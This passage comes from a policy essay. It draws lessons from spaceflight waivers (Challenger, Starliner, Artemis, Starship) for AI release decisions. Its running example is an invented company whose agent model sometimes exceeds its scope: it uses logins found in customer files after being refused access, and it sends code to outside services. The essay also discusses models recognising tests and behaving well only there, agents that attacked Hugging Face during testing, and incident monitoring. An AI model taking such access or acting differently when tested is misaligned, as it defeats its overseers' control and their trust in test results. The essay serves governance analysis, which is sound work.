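so a limit of 1 percent becomes 2.6 percent. Each manager could truthfully have called the request a small change. Mulloy's project defended the O-rings in much the same way, by comparing new damage with damage it had already accepted.

The company can prevent this by measuring every request against the original 1 percent limit and giving each waiver an end date, after which that limit applies again. NASA's extensions for the Artemis I boosters had end dates, and engineers had to revisit their assumptions for each extension.

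The company also needs a running total across its exceptions. If it lets each pilot cause up to 20 overreaches a month and its staff can investigate 100, five pilots use up that capacity. The company must then refuse a sixth, even if it is as well justified as the first. NASA had no such total for the Shuttle's critical items, so each waiver looked small.

When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk under the Frontier Governance Framework, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning may no longer hold. It also decides at least every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. These are useful steps toward an expiry date, but a condition protects people only if somebody notices that it has been met, and an expiry date would not depend on that.

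Anthropic's public *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* could serve as a model for a register of waivers. It preserves old safety goals with their original wording and target dates. One goal, to match the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty at finding ways around its safeguards, had a target of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic marked it complete on 6 October 2026. If a company published its waivers in the same form, outsiders could count them.

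### Who can say no

Mulloy could lift the O-ring constraint that he had imposed, whereas NASA had to persuade the Space Force to grant an exception for the flight termination system on Artemis I. Who can grant exceptions would also matter in the invented company, where the product team knows the model best but wants the revenue.

Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to halt a release, which managers under pressure to ship could not override. Objections would get a written answer and be escalated through a separate channel. The company therefore gives the release decision to a head of release safety whose budget and pay do not depend on sales. The chief executive cannot overrule a refusal but can appeal to the board's safety committee, which must publish its decision. At OpenAI, by contrast, leaders can reject their advisory group's recommendations.

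Starliner shows how a sensible goal can weaken this independence. According to Aerospace America, NASA sometimes let its wish for two crew providers override technical concerns.

Independent reviewers also tend to know less about the models. Barkett and colleagues point out that the expertise to evaluate advanced models builds up mainly inside the companies that make them, so an outsider with a veto might use it badly. Outside evaluators can help by checking the evidence, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposes that the law require developers to engage at least one. In another post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Such reviews are a useful check on the reasoning, but an evaluator with no power over the release can't refuse a waiver.

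### No release with an unexplained anomaly

Starliner carried a crew although both of its uncrewed orbital tests had revealed unexpected thruster problems, according to Scientific American. After Artemis I, by contrast, NASA's engineers reproduced cracking in samples of the heat shield before the agency flew a crew.

The invented team first explains its result by calling the model "overeager". This describes the behavior but doesn't explain it, because it doesn't help anyone predict when the model will overreach. Engineers then sort the 30 runs and find that in 27, a system refused the model access and the model used a login it had found in the customer's files. They can produce this behavior by leaving a login in the files and stop it by removing the login.

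In the other three runs, the model sent code to an outside service, and nobody knows why. The team points out that three runs in 1,000 is 0.3 percent, well under the limit. The rule still blocks the release, because the three runs may be a mild form of something worse. After two weeks, the engineers discover that the company's own tool for running code had stalled each time, and the model had looked for another. They reproduce the behavior by slowing the tool.

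A weakness of the rule is that it rewards a team for declaring an anomaly explained. Starliner's engineers, for example, blamed several thruster failures on sensors. An AI company should accept a cause only when engineers can switch the behavior on and off and someone outside the team has checked the explanation. Staff may also stop reporting anomalies that delay their own work. Barkett and colleagues suggest anonymous, no-fault reporting modeled on aviation, which would make staff less afraid to report but would not relieve the deadline pressure.

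### Exceptions declared before the test

Before Starship's ninth flight, the FAA agreed which failures would not count as mishaps, whereas Shuttle managers saw foam loss happen and then decided it was acceptable.

Suppose the invented team tries the second approach. It argues that 12 of the 30 overreaches should not count because the customer's instructions were ambiguous, and 10 others because they did no harm. That leaves eight in 1,000, or 0.8 percent, and the model passes. Either argument may be right, but the team made both after seeing how many runs it needed to remove, and nobody searched the other 970 runs for overreaches the graders missed. The company should let the team use these exclusions only in a new test with new runs.

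The team now plans to remove stored logins and block outside connections during the pilot. Before testing that setup, it commits in writing to running 300 different tasks and counting any overreach as a failure. The model completes all 300 without overreaching. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the Shuttle's foam strikes, the team can be 95 percent confident that the overreach rate in this setup is below about 3/300, or 1 percent.

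The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. The team would learn much less from 300 small variations on ten tasks. If the model recognized nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, only 30 runs would count, and the figure would rise to about 10 percent. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. The invented company would have to set that threshold, too, before the 300 runs.

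Nobody can list every outcome in advance, as the loss of the booster on Starship's ninth flight showed. So any outcome not on the company's list should count as a failure until the independent official decides otherwise.

### Incident classes set in advance

The FAA could classify the booster's loss on Starship's twelfth flight within days because it had already defined what counts as a mishap. NASA, whose rules were more ambiguous, took more than 20 months to declare a mishap for Starliner. The company avoids that delay by agreeing on the classes before the pilot begins.

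| Class | Event | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model changes, deletes or exposes data outside its scope | The pilot stops, and the company tells the customer and its outside evaluator within 24 hours |
| B | The model reaches a system outside its scope but does no harm | Staff investigate, and the twentieth such event ends the pilot |
| C | A safeguard blocks an attempt to leave the scope | Staff count the attempts and review them every week |

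Twenty overreaches in 2,000 tasks is exactly the 1 percent limit. If the restrictions did not work and the rate stayed at 3 percent, the pilot would reach its twentieth overreach after about 670 tasks, or roughly ten days. Class C exists because people tend to treat near misses, such as blocked attempts, as successes.

OpenAI's incident plan contains procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident and how severe it is. The company relies more on discretion when a model departs from what its developers intended. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 with six reports of such behavior, describes how the company will track and disclose these cases. Senior safety staff decide which cases need further investigation, though OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI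 misalignment incidents*. One of the disclosed incidents dated from October 2025, but under the new policy OpenAI aims to inform the public even before it has finished investigating.

### The finished waiver

| Item | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The model exceeds its scope in no more than 1 percent of standard test runs |
| Shortfall | 30 of 1,000 runs, or 3 percent |
| Reason not to wait | Customers have known security flaws that the model can repair during the four weeks of retraining that remain |
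| Permission | A pilot with 40 customers and at most 2,000 tasks |
| Conditions | No stored logins within reach, no outside connections, and a permanent record of every action |
| Evidence | Engineers reproduced both causes on demand; 300 varied runs in the pilot setup produced no overreach |
| Known gaps | The model may have recognized some tests, and real customers' systems will differ from the test systems |
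| If the evidence is wrong | At the original rate, staff could still investigate all of the roughly 60 overreaches |
| Approval | The head of release safety, with any objections and the written replies attached |
| Expiry | After 30 days, after 2,000 tasks, or when anyone changes the model, whichever comes first |
| Renewal | Requires new evidence; a pilot without incidents is not enough |
| Closing condition | The retrained model overreaches no more than four times in 1,000 new runs of the standard test |

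The closing condition is stricter than it looks, because a model with a true overreach rate of 1 percent would average ten overreaches in 1,000 runs and have only about a 3 percent chance of four or fewer.

The head of release safety could still reasonably refuse. The company should first check the reason given for not waiting, which is the strongest part of the request. If customers can repair the flaws in another way, the waiver mostly lets the company start earning revenue four weeks earlier. If the model wrote advertisements instead, the company would have no safety reason to release it early and should finish retraining.

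### When a limit should give way

Some limits are poorly chosen, possibly including the thick-cloud lightning rule and the 12-month limit on the SLS boosters. Frequent waivers may be a sign of a poorly chosen limit, so they are a reason to re-examine the rule as well as the managers who granted them.

Rigid rules can also increase the danger. If the hypothetical company's current model exceeds its scope in 5 percent of runs, refusing to release a new model that does so less often keeps customers on the worse one. The company should apply the limit to both models. If it can't withdraw the old one, it has a good argument for replacing it with the new one, in the restricted setup, even though neither meets the limit.

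Starliner's approach to the space station in 2024 is the strongest case against banning all departures from flight rules, because investigators judged that backing away to comply with them could have put the astronauts in more danger.

Developers need a narrow provision for such emergencies. The manager on duty could depart from a rule immediately if following it would put people in greater danger, and the independent official would review the decision within two days. Losing a customer would not qualify. These emergencies should be rarer in AI releases than in flight, because a company can usually keep an unreleased model switched off, while Starliner's controllers could not pause the flight to think.

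### Where the comparison with rockets breaks down

An AI model can do harm before its developer decides to release it, whereas a rocket exposes no one to the risks of flight until it launches. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. Developers therefore need criteria for training and internal use as well as for release. OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI had described its safeguards for each of these stages. It relies more on containment during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model behaving well once the model has wider access.

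An exception for an AI model can have effects on a larger scale than a Shuttle waiver, which put one crew at risk on one flight, because many copies of the model can run at once. If 10,000 copies each did 100 tasks a day and overreached 3 percent of the time, there would be 30,000 overreaches a day, probably with the same few causes. A waiver's expiry date also has little effect if someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it for download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Waivers like the one above therefore make sense only for models that run on computers the developer controls.

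Being able to copy a model also makes it easier to test. The Shuttle flew 135 times in 30 years, while a company might test a model 300 times in a day. AI developers therefore have less excuse than NASA did for relying on a handful of past successes.

A deeper problem is the lack of a settled theory of how models fail. Thiokol's engineers could cool a rubber ring and measure how slowly it sprang back. No comparable law predicts how often a behavior seen 3 percent of the time in a test will occur in a customer's system, and further training can change a model's behavior in ways that earlier tests don't cover. Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is an anomaly at all. They argue that this makes drift more worrying, since people can't correct what they can't see. Without a settled theory, the fifth safeguard is also harder to apply, because engineers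 may find what triggers a behavior without learning why it occurs.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

No one has yet compared AI developers that use these safeguards with developers that don't, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The best evidence for automatic monitoring is a replay of the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, OpenAI's new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents had breached the company. OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be.

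GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can hold a model back. But Mowshowitz reports that Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favored holding it back. The criterion would be harder to uphold if a model overreached but customers wanted it anyway.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed an early stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. The company said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would wait longer if its safety work fell short. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, although that total doesn't show how many were serious. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve future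 ones. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic's wait might grow.

Proposals for outside control are more developed than the evidence for it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic (2026) had already proposed in June that governments require developers to disclose incidents. Mowshowitz writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could define an overreach the same way for every company, so that a 1 percent limit meant the same thing at each.

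Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether developers are learning or drifting. A learning company's policy changes should follow new safety information, while a drifting company's should follow its competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause, which it justified by what competitors might do, fits drift, while OpenAI's tighter controls after the Hugging Face attack fit learning. The test is imperfect because companies choose which reasons to publish, and a safety finding and a competitor's release can arrive in the same month. It would work better if companies published their waivers, with the date of each request and the evidence the team had at the time.
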